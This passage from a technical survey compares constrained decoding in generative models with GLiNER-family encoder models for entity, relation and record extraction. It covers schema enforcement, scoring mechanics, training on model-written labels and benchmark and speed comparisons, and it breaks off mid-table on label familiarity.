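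For the larger models, enforcing the schema changed how many outputs were valid but barely affected the quality of the valid ones. For the small models, it roughly halved that quality. On the short problems, this loss roughly cancelled the gain in validity for the three smallest models. On the calendar task, validity had no room to improve, so enforcement only lowered the quality of the small models' outputs.

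Part of the measured decline in quality could come from counting more answers to hard problems. A model tends to break the format on these problems, so the newly valid answers are worse than average. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ray also counted correct answers in malformed outputs, and the total number of correct answers still fell.

The task probably matters as much as the size of the model. A two-step sum requires an intermediate result, and a schema with one field for the answer leaves nowhere to write it. Copying a name from a transcript requires no intermediate result. Ray's problems aren't extraction tasks, so the results on them are more relevant to schemas that contain totals, classifications or other derived values than to lists of names. But the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of model size, because none of these studies ran the large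 models on Ray's problems or the smallest ones on the meeting transcripts.

The decline that Ferguson and colleagues measured has a different cause. A provider that refuses a schema returns nothing, so validity falls to zero however capable the model is. Chavan and Ray ran the models themselves, with schemas their software could handle, and didn't have this problem.

### Reasoning before the answer

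If the trouble is that the model has no room to work, the developer can give it some. In a smaller experiment with four models, Ray compared several ways of doing this:

| Method | Valid | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt only | 70.0% | 31.5% |
| Enforced, answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Enforced, with a field for reasoning | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then an enforced answer | 100% | 40.7% |

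The reasoning field has to come before the answer, because a decoder can only use what it has already written. One of the schemas that Singh and colleagues print lists the answer first and "reasoning" last, so the model can use that field to justify its answer but not to change it.

Semin and colleagues noticed that, without an enforced schema, some models wrote brief reasoning before the JSON without being asked, which could improve the answer. Enforcing the schema from the first token prevents that reasoning. Reasoning models largely avoid the problem because the software usually applies the mask only after the reasoning ends. Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, so their scores may understate what the same models achieve with it.

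Alternatively, the model can first write a complete draft in any form, then produce the final JSON under the mask with the draft in its context. Reddy, Walker and colleagues proposed such a method in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). In the "organism" example, a draft that said "location" would make the model much more likely to start with the right token. Chavan suggests that a draft might also lead the model to include the missing email, since it could mention both actions before formatting them. That seems optimistic for Qwen3-0.6B, which left out the email even without constraints.

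A draft uses extra tokens, and the model has to copy every value from it into the final answer, where it can make copying errors. If the draft is already good JSON, a program can repair it without the model. Ray did this for the calendar entries and kept the 91.5%, which was inevitable because the program didn't change any values.

An even simpler repair is to check the output and send any error message back to the model, as *LitXBench* did. The model can then correct the format without a mask restricting its first attempt. This works best when invalid outputs are rare. It can't correct wrong values in a valid output, because the check produces no error message.

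### Smaller schemas

A developer can also divide a large schema into parts and make a separate request for each. Ten requests of about 37 fields would cover the financial schema on which all six models failed. A failed request would then lose a tenth of the record instead of all of it. Ferguson and colleagues leave this to future work, so their results don't show how much it would help.

Splitting alone probably won't be enough. The résumé schema has only 31 fields, yet all the providers rejected it in their structured output modes, so the number of fields wasn't the obstacle. A developer may also have to flatten the nesting or remove features that the provider doesn't support. The developer can easily check whether the provider accepts the schema by sending it before processing any documents.

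Splitting the schema also requires the model to process the document again for each part. The financial filings average about 140,000 input tokens, so ten requests would use 1.4 million. Caching the document between requests reduces the cost, since in July 2026 OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal price for input that GPT-5.5 had recently processed. The parts can also contradict each other, for instance if one request extracts quarterly figures and another extracts annual ones.

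For long lists, splitting the document makes more sense than splitting the schema. A request for the holdings on pages 1 to 10 uses the same fields as a request for all of them, but the model has far fewer records to write. The program then has to join the lists and handle records that run across a page break.

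## How unified encoder models score spans and relations

A unified encoder model scores combinations of a span in the input and a label from the user, instead of generating text under restrictions as in constrained decoding. An ordinary program then builds the answer from the combinations that score high enough.

Developers have built unified encoder models since 2023. *Universal Information Extraction as Unified Semantic Matching* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presented USM, which encodes the labels and the text together and scores links between tokens. In "Monet was born in Paris, the capital of France", a link from the label "person" to "Monet" marks him as a person, and other links connect Monet and Paris to the label "birth place". *RexUIE* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presented a model that runs the encoder several times to extract records with more than two spans. It first finds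 the person "Leonard Parker", then uses that result to find his university, Harvard, and then uses both to find his degree, a PhD. Mirror (2023) connects the spans of a record in a graph, and *RexUniNLU* (2024) extended RexUIE to text classification. GLiNER is simpler than these models because it compares whole spans with labels.

### Scoring spans against labels

GLiNER's input is a single sequence. It starts with the label names, each with a special marker token in front of it, followed by a separator and the text. The model then works in five steps:

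1. **Encode.** The encoder reads the labels and the text together, so the vector for "Turing" can draw on the label "person" as well as on the rest of the sentence.
2. **Represent the labels.** The model takes the vector of the marker in front of each label and passes it through a small network.
3. **Represent the spans.** For each span, it joins the vectors of the first and last words and passes the result through another small network.
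4. **Score.** It multiplies the span vector and the label vector number by number and adds up the products (the dot product). A function called the sigmoid turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1.
5. **Select.** A program discards every combination that doesn't exceed a threshold. It accepts the rest from the highest score down, skipping any span that overlaps one it has already accepted.

For a span from word i to word j and a label t, the score is

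score(i, j, t) = σ(sᵢⱼ · qₜ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where sᵢⱼ is the span vector and qₜ is the label vector.

Zaratiana and colleagues limited spans to 12 words. A 100-word text then has 100 spans of one word, 99 of two words and so on down to 89 of twelve words, for a total of 1,134. With five labels, the model computes 5,670 scores. Without the limit, the same text would have 5,050 spans, and a 1,000-word text would have 500,500 instead of 11,934.

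Suppose the text includes the earlier sentence about John's trip to Tokyo, and three of the scores are as follows:

| Span and label | Dot product | After the sigmoid | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo" as a location | 1.2 | 0.77 | kept | kept |
| "sushi" as a location | −0.4 | 0.40 | kept | dropped |
| "John" as a location | −1.5 | 0.18 | dropped | dropped |

GLiNER's scores for one span don't have to add up to 1. With constrained decoding, a schema without a "none" option forced the generative model to label "sushi" as a location or an organization. GLiNER can give "sushi" a low score for both labels, so it doesn't need a "none" option.

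GLiNER's training also treats every pair of a span and a label as a separate yes-or-no question, so it directly penalizes the model for wrong answers, such as giving "sushi" a high score as a location. A decoder trained to write a list of entities doesn't get this direct signal about wrong pairs.

This works better when the training prompts include some labels that don't occur in the passage. When Zaratiana and colleagues used only labels that did occur, precision was 49.3 and recall 58.1. When half the labels were absent from the passage, precision rose to 62.3 and recall to 59.7. With three quarters absent, precision fell to 61.1 and recall to 56.5, presumably because the model predicted too few spans.

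### Scoring relations between entities

Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues (2026), in *GLiNER-Relex*, added relations to this design. The user supplies a list of entity labels and a list of relation labels, and the encoder reads both together with the text. The model finds the entities first, with a threshold of 0.3. It then forms every ordered pair of them, joins the two span vectors and passes the result through a small network to get one vector for the pair. The dot product of this vector with a relation label's vector gives the score for that relation:

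p₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ = network(sₐ, sᵦ), score(a, b, r) = p₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ · qᵣ

Here a is the head entity, b is the tail entity and r is the relation label. The head's vector always comes first, so the model can give (Turing, London) and (London, Turing) different scores. With the labels "born in" and "lived in", the Turing sentence requires four scores. Suppose they come out like this after the sigmoid:

| Triple | Score | Threshold 0.5 |
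|---|---|---|
| (Turing, born in, London) | 0.90 | kept |
| (Turing, lived in, London) | 0.52 | kept |
| (London, born in, Turing) | 0.15 | dropped |
| (London, lived in, Turing) | 0.08 | dropped |

The reversed triples fail, as they should, but "lived in" passes even though the sentence doesn't support it. So an encoder, like a decoder, can return an unsupported relation.

The number of scores grows quickly with the number of entities. The 20 entities in the earlier example form 380 ordered pairs, and DocRED has 96 relation labels, which makes 36,480 scores. Almost all of them are chances for a false relation. Five wrongly extracted entities would add more by raising the number of pairs from 380 to 600.

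Stepanov and colleagues confirm that GLiNER-Relex loses precision in passages with many entities. Their code includes an optional step that first estimates whether two entities are related, much like the yes-or-no step Pi and colleagues used with a decoder. The released model doesn't use it, and they leave a comparison of its variants to future work.

They also argue that a joint model stops entity errors from spreading to relations, because both tasks share one encoder. Sharing the encoder may reduce this spread, but it can't prevent it, because the model only pairs entities it has found. If it misses Turing, it also misses every relation that involves him.

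A high score also doesn't guarantee that the entities suit the relation. According to the model card for Fastino's *GLiNER2.5 Base*, a more recent model from the company behind GLiNER2, ordinary extraction may return a "works for" relation whose head isn't a person. A separate mode lets the user require a person as the head and an organization as the tail. It then searches for the best set of entities and relations that follows these rules, and reports if none exists. Such a rule would exclude (London, born in, Turing) whatever its score, but not (Turing, lived in, London).

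### Classification and records

*GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) combines entity recognition, text classification and record extraction in one encoder. The user can request all three at once and add a short description to each label.

For classification, the labels again come before the text, each with a marker. For the review "This movie is amazing!", the labels might be "positive", "negative" and "neutral". After encoding, each marker's vector depends on both its label and the review, and a small network turns that vector into a number. If several labels may apply, the model applies the sigmoid to each number separately. If exactly one must apply, it converts the numbers into shares that add up to 1 and picks the label with the largest share.

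This single-choice mode always returns an answer, so it has the same weakness as a decoder's schema without a "none" option. An example contract schema in the *GLiNER2* model card avoids this by offering "automatic", "manual" and "none" as renewal choices.

Records are harder because the model has to keep the fields of different records apart. For "iPhone costs $999. Galaxy is $899." and a product record with a name and a price, GLiNER2 works as follows:

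1. **Count the records.** A small network predicts from the vector of the marker before "product" that the text describes two products.
2. **Copy the fields.** The model makes two versions of the vector for "name" and two for "price", by combining each with a learned vector for the record's number.
3. **Match the spans.** It compares the four vectors with the spans in the text and picks the best match for each. This gives iPhone with $999 and Galaxy with $899.

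The counting network can only predict numbers from 0 to 19, so the model can't extract all 30 products from a price list in one pass. A wrong count also causes errors, however well the model scores the spans. If a text mentions an iPhone and a Galaxy but the model predicts one product, it has to leave one of them out.

A record has only one level of fields, whereas the sports schema Ferguson and colleagues tested with decoders had six levels of nesting. Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiNER2 on entities and classification but not on records, because they found no established zero-shot benchmark for them, so their results don't show how often the count is right.

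### The errors that remain

Scoring removes some of the errors in the earlier taxonomy and leaves the rest:

| Error | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented span | No | Every extracted span is a stretch of the input |
| Invented label | No | The model scores only the labels it receives |
| Unparseable output | No | An ordinary program writes the output |
| Unclear position of a repeated span | No | The model scores each occurrence separately |
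| Wrong type | Yes | The wrong label may score highest |
| Boundary error | Yes | A longer or shorter span may score highest |
| Over-extraction | Yes | An ordinary word may pass the threshold |
| Omission | Yes | The right span may fall below the threshold |
| False or reversed relation | Yes | A wrong triple may pass the threshold |

The output includes positions, so no search is necessary. *Advanced Usage*, a page of GLiNER's documentation, describes each result as a record with its start and end character. The two mentions of "harry potter" in the earlier question would have separate positions and could have different labels.

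A lower threshold misses fewer true entities but extracts more false ones. Published settings for entities range from 0.3 in GLiNER-Relex to 0.5 in the original GLiNER, and the best value depends on the text and on which error does more harm. A developer who saves the scores can try several thresholds on a labelled sample without running the model again.

Changing the score threshold cannot correct a wrong type. If "Paris" in "Paris Hilton" scores 0.8 as a location and the full name scores 0.6 as a person, the program accepts the location first and then skips the person because the spans overlap. Raising the threshold to 0.7 still leaves the location and only removes the person before the overlap check.

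Boundary errors can be very common when the user and the training data divide text differently. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested five models of this family on finding personal data in Russian texts. None scored above an F1 of 6.6 on addresses, because the models tended to return the street, city and flat number as separate entities. A program that merged the pieces raised the scores to between 35.9 and 68.7.

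The training data for their own models had the same bias. It contained about 26,000 streets and 25,000 cities but only 3,600 full addresses.

The program that merged the pieces also lowered one GLiNER2 model's score on personal names from 85.2 to 60.6. Minko and colleagues suggest that this model returned names in fragments, but fragments would have lowered its score before merging too. The merging or the label conversion probably caused much of the drop.

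### Long spans, long documents and large label sets

The 12-word limit rarely matters for names. But if a user wants to extract a 30-word termination clause from a contract, the model never scores the full clause, so no threshold can recover it. *The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026) mentions legal and scientific texts as cases where the limit may be too low.

A model can also score words instead of spans. For each label, it estimates whether a word starts an entity, ends one or lies inside one. The program accepts a span if the start score of its first word, the end score of its last word and the inside scores of all its words pass the threshold. For 100 words and five labels, this takes 1,500 scores instead of 5,670 and needs no limit on span length. But one low score in the middle of a long clause makes the program reject the whole clause. GLiNER2.5 instead pairs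 likely starts with likely ends, so a span can have any length that fits in the model's input window.

Long documents also cause omissions. In tests of GLiNER-Relex, Stepanov and colleagues cut off documents after 2,048 words, which removed any relation involving later text. They add that many encoders were originally trained on sequences shorter than 512 tokens and may not work as well on longer ones.

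A developer can split the document into overlapping chunks, but the model can then find a relation only if both entities are in the same chunk. The GLiNER2.5 model card gives an example with 384-word chunks that overlap by 64 words. With these settings, neighbouring words always share a chunk, and entities more than 384 words apart never do. For many distances in between, whether two entities share a chunk depends on where the chunk boundaries fall.

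Large label sets are difficult for the original GLiNER because the labels share an input with the text. It was trained with at most 25 entity types per sentence. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. If a text has 300 tokens and each label takes three, the input has 330 tokens with ten labels. With 1,000 labels, it has 3,300 tokens, and the encoder makes 100 times as many comparisons.

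*The Million-Label NER* solves this with two encoders, one for the text and one for the labels. The label vectors no longer depend on the text, so a program can compute them once and store them, even for a vocabulary with millions of medical concepts. This design can still choose the wrong medical code, but it can't produce one that doesn't exist, unlike the prompted models in the study by Born and colleagues, which often did.

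The drawback is that the label and the text no longer influence each other's vectors. Stepanov and colleagues argue that this matters little, since the meaning of a label such as "person" hardly depends on the text, and their models were about as accurate overall as those with a shared encoder. They suspect that a shared encoder may be better on HarveyNER and FabNER, two datasets where entity types and boundaries depend heavily on context. Their results support this only partly, since models with a shared encoder did better on HarveyNER but about equally well on FabNER.

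Separate encoders make a large label set practical, but each added label creates more chances for a false match. If one score in a thousand is wrongly above the threshold, a 100-word text yields about six false candidates with five labels and more than 1,100 with a thousand labels. The program would discard many of them because they overlap, but it might discard correct entities too. Labels with similar meanings are also hard to distinguish. In the GLiNER-Relex paper, Stepanov and colleagues write that performance on large sets of fine-grained relation labels could still improve.

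### Values that are not in the text

An encoder that returns spans can't rewrite them. It can extract "5 February 1985" but can't convert it to "1985-02-05", which a database might require. A separate program can convert dates and amounts afterwards if it recognizes the original format. The encoder also can't extract "breast cancer" from "breast and ovarian cancer" as one entity, because the two words aren't next to each other.

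Such a model also can't calculate or infer a new value. The contract in the GLiNER2 example takes effect on January 1, 2024, runs for 24 months and costs $15,000 a month. GLiNER2 can return these three values, but not the end date or the total of $360,000. A decoder can write both, though it may get them wrong. The only exception is a value from a list of choices the user supplies. If "hardware" is on the list, GLiNER2 can label a product with it even if the word doesn't occur in the text.

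GLiNER2 also cannot follow long conditional instructions. A label description could include the earlier hotel rule that a company booking for 11 or more clients counts as business, but the model reduces the label and its description to one vector. It cannot find the number of clients, compare it with 11 and then choose a label. A decoder can write out these steps before it answers.

Developers can move some rules into the surrounding program. GLiNER2.5 lets them require, for example, that a request with the intent "delete" also has the effect "delete". Its rules only govern which labels can occur together, so the hotel rule would still need a program that extracts the number and checks it.

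### Training labels written by language models

USM and RexUIE learned from human annotations, question-answering datasets and text that programs had matched with databases. The GLiNER models learn mainly from labels written by generative models:

| Model | Main training data | Labels written by |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER | 44,889 passages | ChatGPT |
| GLiNER2 | 254,334 texts | GPT-4o |
| GLiNER with two encoders | 8 to 10 million texts | GPT-4o |
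| GLiNER-Relex | about 1 million sentences and 50,000 longer texts | Qwen3-32B |

GPT-4o also generated nearly half of GLiNER2's training texts. For GLiNER-Relex, Stepanov and colleagues added about 3,000 examples that Gemini labelled and then corrected in a second pass.

The encoders may therefore inherit some of the mistakes described in earlier sections. Training requires a position in the text for every entity, which should exclude most invented names. Over-extractions, wrong types and false relations can still enter the training data as correct answers, because they involve words that appear in the text.

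None of these papers measures how many mistakes the encoders pick up this way. GLiNER scored higher than ChatGPT on 19 of 20 entity recognition datasets, so it doesn't simply reproduce ChatGPT's answers. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones won't. In Sun's test, for instance, GPT-5.2 usually recorded a relation in one direction and left out its inverse. If an encoder's training labels have that gap, the encoder learns to give the missing triple a low score, as if it were wrong.

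## Encoders and decoders compared on the same tasks

Whether an encoder or a decoder scores higher depends largely on how much training each has had for the task. In 2023, encoders trained on a dataset scored far above ChatGPT, which was given only instructions. When neither model has trained on the dataset, a small encoder often matches a much larger decoder. When both have trained on it, neither scores consistently higher, but the decoder takes far longer to process each text.

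### ChatGPT against fine-tuned BERT

Li and colleagues compared zero-shot ChatGPT with BERT models trained on each dataset in turn. The table gives F1 scores for some of their tests.

| Task | Dataset | BERT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the type of a given entity | BBN | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| Choose the type of a given entity | OntoNotes | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Find and label entities | CoNLL-2003 | 92.8 | 67.2 |
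| Find and label entities | OntoNotes | 89.2 | 51.1 |
| Choose the relation of a given pair | SemEval-2010 | 89.1 | 42.5 |
| Choose the relation of a given pair | TACRED | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Find entities and relations: entities | SciERC | 65.4 | 25.9 |
| Find entities and relations: relations | SciERC | 43.0 | 5.5 |

ChatGPT did better than BERT only when it was given the entity and had to choose its type. Its worst result here was 5.5, for relations on SciERC, partly because it missed entities.

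These scores probably exaggerate ChatGPT's weakness. When ChatGPT could name types freely, three experts judged 93.3% of its answers reasonable on a sample from CoNLL-2003. When it had to choose from the dataset's labels, only 69.0% of its answers matched the annotations. But "reasonable" is a more lenient standard than an exact match, and the experts didn't grade BERT's answers this way.

BERT's confidence was also more informative. Li and colleagues measured calibration error, which is roughly the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On SemEval-2010, it was 0.02 for BERT and 0.46 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's average confidence was 87% for right answers and 84% for wrong ones, so a developer could hardly have used it to choose which answers to review. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because ChatGPT had to write its confidence as a number, while BERT's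 came from the probabilities it computed.

### Zero-shot entity recognition

GLiNER made it possible to compare encoders and decoders more evenly, with both tested zero-shot. The table shows average F1 scores on seven test sets about films, restaurants, AI, literature, music, politics and science. The figures come from the GLiNER paper by Zaratiana and colleagues and from Zamai and colleagues, who collected most of them from other papers.

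| Model | Kind | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | decoder | not published | 47.5 |
| UniversalNER | decoder | 13 billion | 55.6 |
| GoLLIE | decoder | 7 billion | 58.4 |
| GLiNER, medium | encoder | 90 million | 55.4 |
| GLiNER, large | encoder | 300 million | 60.9 |
| GNER, LLaMA version | decoder | 7 billion | 66.1 |
| GNER, T5 version | encoder and decoder | 11 billion | 69.1 |

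The most informative comparison is between GLiNER and UniversalNER, which were trained on the same texts with the same ChatGPT labels. The medium GLiNER almost matched UniversalNER, a decoder about 140 times its size, and the large one beat it by five points. But both versions of GNER, which was also trained on those texts, scored higher than GLiNER, so these results don't show that scoring spans is better than generating an answer. The best model here, a version of GNER, processes the text in both directions and then generates its answer.

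GLiNER's 13-point lead over ChatGPT is less reliable than it looks, because it shrinks to seven points without the film dataset. ChatGPT scored 5.3 on that dataset, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna. Such a low score probably comes from the prompt or from how the researchers parsed the answers.

On a wider set of 20 datasets, the large GLiNER model averaged 47.8, compared with 45.7 for the 7-billion-parameter UniversalNER and 36.5 for ChatGPT. UniversalNER did better than GLiNER on tweets and on CoNLL-2003, where it scored 72.2 to GLiNER's 64.6.

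The GLiNER model built on an English encoder scored an F1 of only 0.9 in Bengali and 6.6 in Chinese. Although its entity training data was entirely in English, a version built on a multilingual encoder reached 25.9 and 24.3, ahead of ChatGPT's 23.3 and 18.8.

Zaratiana and colleagues later compared GLiNER2 with GPT-4o on five of the seven test sets, leaving out films and restaurants. With only 205 million parameters, GLiNER2 averaged 59.0, close to GPT-4o's 59.9. The older large GLiNER averages 65.3 on the same five sets. GLiNER2's wider range of tasks may have reduced its accuracy on entities.

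GPT-4o's score is surprisingly low. The earlier paper reports an average of 58.9 for GPT-3.5 on the same five sets, using prompts written by another team. On science, GPT-3.5 scored 67.0 and GPT-4o only 51.8. The newer model is unlikely to be 15 points worse at recognizing scientific terms, so the prompts probably explain much of the difference. A better prompt might have put GPT-4o well ahead of GLiNER2.

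**Biomedical text.** *GLiNER-BioMed* (Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro, 2025) trains a version of GLiNER for medicine and biology and tests it on eight datasets with 58 entity types. The large model reached an F1 of 59.8, compared with 48.6 for the best generative model, the 7-billion-parameter UniversalNER. An ordinary GLiNER model scored 53.8, so about half of the 11-point lead did not depend on the biomedical training.

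The other generative models were at a disadvantage. Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning switched off and scored 37.7, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical chat model, ran in a compressed version and scored 36.3. The comparison included none of the leading commercial models.

The GLiNER-BioMed encoder scored far above OpenBioLLM-70B, even though its biomedical training labels ultimately came from that model. OpenBioLLM-70B labelled 10,000 texts, and a smaller model trained on those labels annotated 105,000 more. Annotation was an easier task for OpenBioLLM-70B than the test, because it was given four worked examples and only had to classify a list of noun phrases. GLiNER-BioMed also had a second training stage on 19,000 mostly general texts, some with human labels. Before that stage its precision was 70.1 but its recall was only 30.1, and afterwards its recall was 63.2.

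A few labelled examples changed the scores more than the choice of GLiNER model did. With ten training examples from each dataset, the large GLiNER-BioMed rose from 59.8 to 66.1, and a version with separate encoders for labels and text rose from 54.9 to 70.4. With the full training sets, both scored about 85, as did the ordinary GLiNER, so the advantage of biomedical training had nearly disappeared.

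**Examples in the prompt.** Adding examples to the prompt can also improve a decoder's results without fine-tuning. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), 500 examples in the prompt raised Llama3.1-70B's F1 from 42.4 to 68.5 on one dataset and from 50.4 to 89.7 on another. Zero-shot scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between an encoder and a decoder when a developer has a few hundred labelled sentences.

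Small tests of newer prompted models have given conflicting results. In *GROKE* (2026), a study of navigation instructions, Gemini 3 Pro missed only 4 of 382 places. GLiNER did much worse, but the researchers had asked it for map categories such as "amenity", "leisure" and "highway", which may have been hard to match to the names in the text. The Gemini count also leaves out false positives, and a model that marks too many things as places will miss few real ones.

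In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), GPT-5 tagged every word of the Luxembourgish text as outside any entity, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. The failure looks more like a problem with the prompt or output format than an inability to recognize names, but they didn't investigate it.

### Zero-shot relations and classification

Stepanov and colleagues compared GLiNER-Relex with GPT-5-mini on four relation datasets. Both models had to find the entities as well as the relations. They also tested GLiNER2, which can extract relations too. The table gives F1 scores.

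| Model | CoNLL04 | DocRED | FewRel | CrossRE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-Relex | 40.4 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.4 | 18.6 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| GLiNER2 | 32.9 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Each of the first two models scored highest on two datasets, and GLiNER-Relex's higher average comes almost entirely from DocRED. Without it, the averages are 23.7 and 23.3. DocRED's annotations are incomplete, so the models may also have lost points for correct answers.

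All of these scores are low. Encoders fine-tuned on DocRED score 61 or more, about twice GLiNER-Relex's score. A user who needs to extract relations reliably would have to train either kind of model or check its output.

The differences between encoders are as large as those between encoders and GPT-5-mini. GLiNER2 was the best of the three on FewRel and the worst on the other datasets. (Its scores differ slightly between the paper's text and table. On FewRel, for example, the text gives 16.8 and the table 20.8.) GLiREL, a relation model from the same family, scored only 4.5 on CoNLL04 and 1.4 on CrossRE even though it received the correct entities.

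In text classification, the decoder had a clear lead. On seven datasets, GPT-4o averaged an accuracy of 0.84 and GLiNER2 0.72. GPT-4o was ahead on every one:

| Dataset | Number of labels | GPT-4o | GLiNER2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | 7 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Newsgroup topics | 20 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
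| Requests to Amazon's assistant | 31 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Questions to a bank | 77 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The results on the seventh dataset, another set of film reviews, were nearly the same as on IMDB. GLiNER2 came closest to GPT-4o on film reviews and on the dataset with 77 labels, so the number of labels doesn't explain the gaps.

GPT-4o led by 12 points on classification but by only one on entities, which is odd because it wrote the training labels for both tasks. Annotation conventions may be limiting the entity scores. A model that understands text better can tell that a review is positive, but it cannot guess whether a dataset counts "Italian" as an entity. If conventions are the limit, the classification results are a better measure of how well the two models understand text.

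### With full training data

Zhan and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned decoders with published scores of older models, nearly all built on encoders. On CoNLL-2003, LLaMA3.1-8B led BERT-MRC by 0.8 points, but comparing the best decoder with the best older model on each dataset gives a less favourable picture of decoders:

| Dataset | Text | Best decoder | Best older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
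| CoNLL-2003 | news | 93.85 | 93.64 | +0.2 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | mixed | 91.28 | 92.07 | −0.8 |
| ACE2005 (nested) | mixed | 88.02 | 90.00 | −2.0 |
| GENIA (nested) | biomedical | 79.73 | 83.75 | −4.0 |

The four-point gap on GENIA depends on BERT-MRC alone. The other three encoders scored between 80.3 and 80.8, about one point above the best decoder. BERT-MRC's score may also be slightly too high, because its listed precision and recall give an F1 of 83.1.

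Decoders may fall behind on GENIA because of its nested entities, more than because they lack biomedical knowledge, as Zhan and colleagues suggest. Obeidat and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five medical and biomedical datasets, alongside four encoders with 336 to 435 million parameters. They used a tagging format that doesn't allow nested entities. Both decoders beat all four encoders on one of the datasets, JNLPBA, which takes its text from GENIA, so a lack of biomedical knowledge is a doubtful explanation for the gap.

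Each column in the next table shows the best F1 for that kind of model. Strict scores count only exact matches, while relaxed scores count any overlap and ignore the type.

| Dataset | Encoder, strict | Decoder, strict | Encoder, relaxed | Decoder, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNLPBA | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| BioRED | 89.1 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 91.4 |
| ChemProt | 50.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
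| BC5CDR | 88.9 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| Reddit-Impacts | 23.8 | 31.7 | 40.3 | 41.3 |

Decoders led by about two points on three datasets and were slightly behind on BioRED. Their eight-point lead on Reddit-Impacts, a set of posts about drug use, is much less certain because the test set has only 80 entities. Under relaxed scoring, the lead shrinks to one point, so the decoders were mainly better at identifying entity boundaries or types.

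Obeidat and colleagues conclude that decoders are clearly better at entities of three or more words. Decoders led on four of their datasets, by about two to four points on the three larger ones, but on BC5CDR the best encoder led by three points (84.7 against 81.7).

GLiNER's zero-shot lead over UniversalNER also reversed after both models were trained on data from all 20 datasets. UniversalNER then averaged 84.8 and the large GLiNER 82.9. More than a third of that difference comes from TweetNER7, where UniversalNER scored 65.8 and GLiNER 51.4. GLiNER may have been less prepared for informal text, where it was already weak in the zero-shot test.

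A fine-tuned decoder can still do other tasks, while a fine-tuned BERT tagger can only tag. Zhan and colleagues tested two of their fine-tuned decoders on general benchmarks, and most scores stayed within about four points of their values before fine-tuning. On DROP, a reading test whose answers are often names or other short spans, the scores rose by 25 and 45 points.

### Time and hardware

Stepanov and colleagues timed GLiNER-Relex and GPT-5-mini on 50 web texts averaging 288 words, using six entity types and 50 relation labels. GLiNER-Relex took 0.9 seconds per text on one graphics card, while GPT-5-mini took 64 seconds through OpenAI's service, including the network connection and the model's reasoning before it answers. A lower reasoning setting would have been faster, though probably less accurate.

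The paper calculates from these times that GLiNER-Relex has 70 times the throughput of GPT-5-mini, assuming that the user sends one text at a time. At that pace, a million texts would take GLiNER-Relex about 10 days and GPT-5-mini about two years. But a user can send many requests to a commercial service at once, and with 100 running in parallel, GPT-5-mini would finish in about a week. The difference would then be in price, for which the paper gives no figures.

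Obeidat and colleagues ran all their models on their own hardware, so their timings don't include network delays. On JNLPBA, the best encoder took 0.05 seconds per text and the best decoder took 2.1 seconds. On BioRED, where the texts are about four times longer, the BERT encoders took 0.04 seconds and the decoders took 10 to 12. The word-by-word tagging format slowed the decoders further, because long BioRED tags such as "DiseaseOrPhenotypicFeature" split into several tokens. Shorter tags or a shorter output format would make the decoders considerably faster. The decoders also needed two H100 graphics cards, while the encoders needed only one.

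Classification takes a decoder much less time because the answer is only a label. With 50 labels, GPT-4o answered in 0.46 seconds through OpenAI's service, and GLiNER2 took 0.21 seconds on a CPU. An older encoder method based on DeBERTa was slower than both, at 17 seconds, because it reads the text again for every label.

Fine-tuning a decoder can take almost the same time and memory as fine-tuning an encoder. On the same graphics card, Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA3.1-8B on CoNLL-2003 in 2.4 hours with 28 gigabytes of memory, and BERT-MRC in 2.3 hours with 22 gigabytes. They reduced what LLaMA needed by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The extra computation for a decoder therefore comes mainly from running it after training, so it matters more to someone with a million texts than to someone with a thousand.

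### Labels the models have already seen

A zero-shot model may have trained on the labels used to test it. Zamai and colleagues found that 52 of the 55 labels in the seven test sets (95%) also occur in the training data of GLiNER, UniversalNER and GNER, compared with 22% for GoLLIE. The test texts were new to all four models.

Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, proposed a way to measure this overlap. For each test label, a program compares its meaning with the label of every entity in the training data and gives each a similarity from 0 to 1. It keeps the K highest values, sorts them and takes a weighted average in which the first counts most:

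familiarity = (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s_K/K) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

They set K to 1,000. For a smaller example, suppose K is 3 and the test label is "person". If the training data contains two entities labelled "person" and the next closest label has a similarity of 0.4, the familiarity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.13) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.33) = 0.89. With K at 1,000, a label reaches the maximum of 1 if the training data has at least 1,000 entities with exactly that label.

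They then trained the same GLiNER architecture on five different datasets and tested each version on the seven test sets:

| Training data | Familiarity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.56 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.70 | 38.0 |
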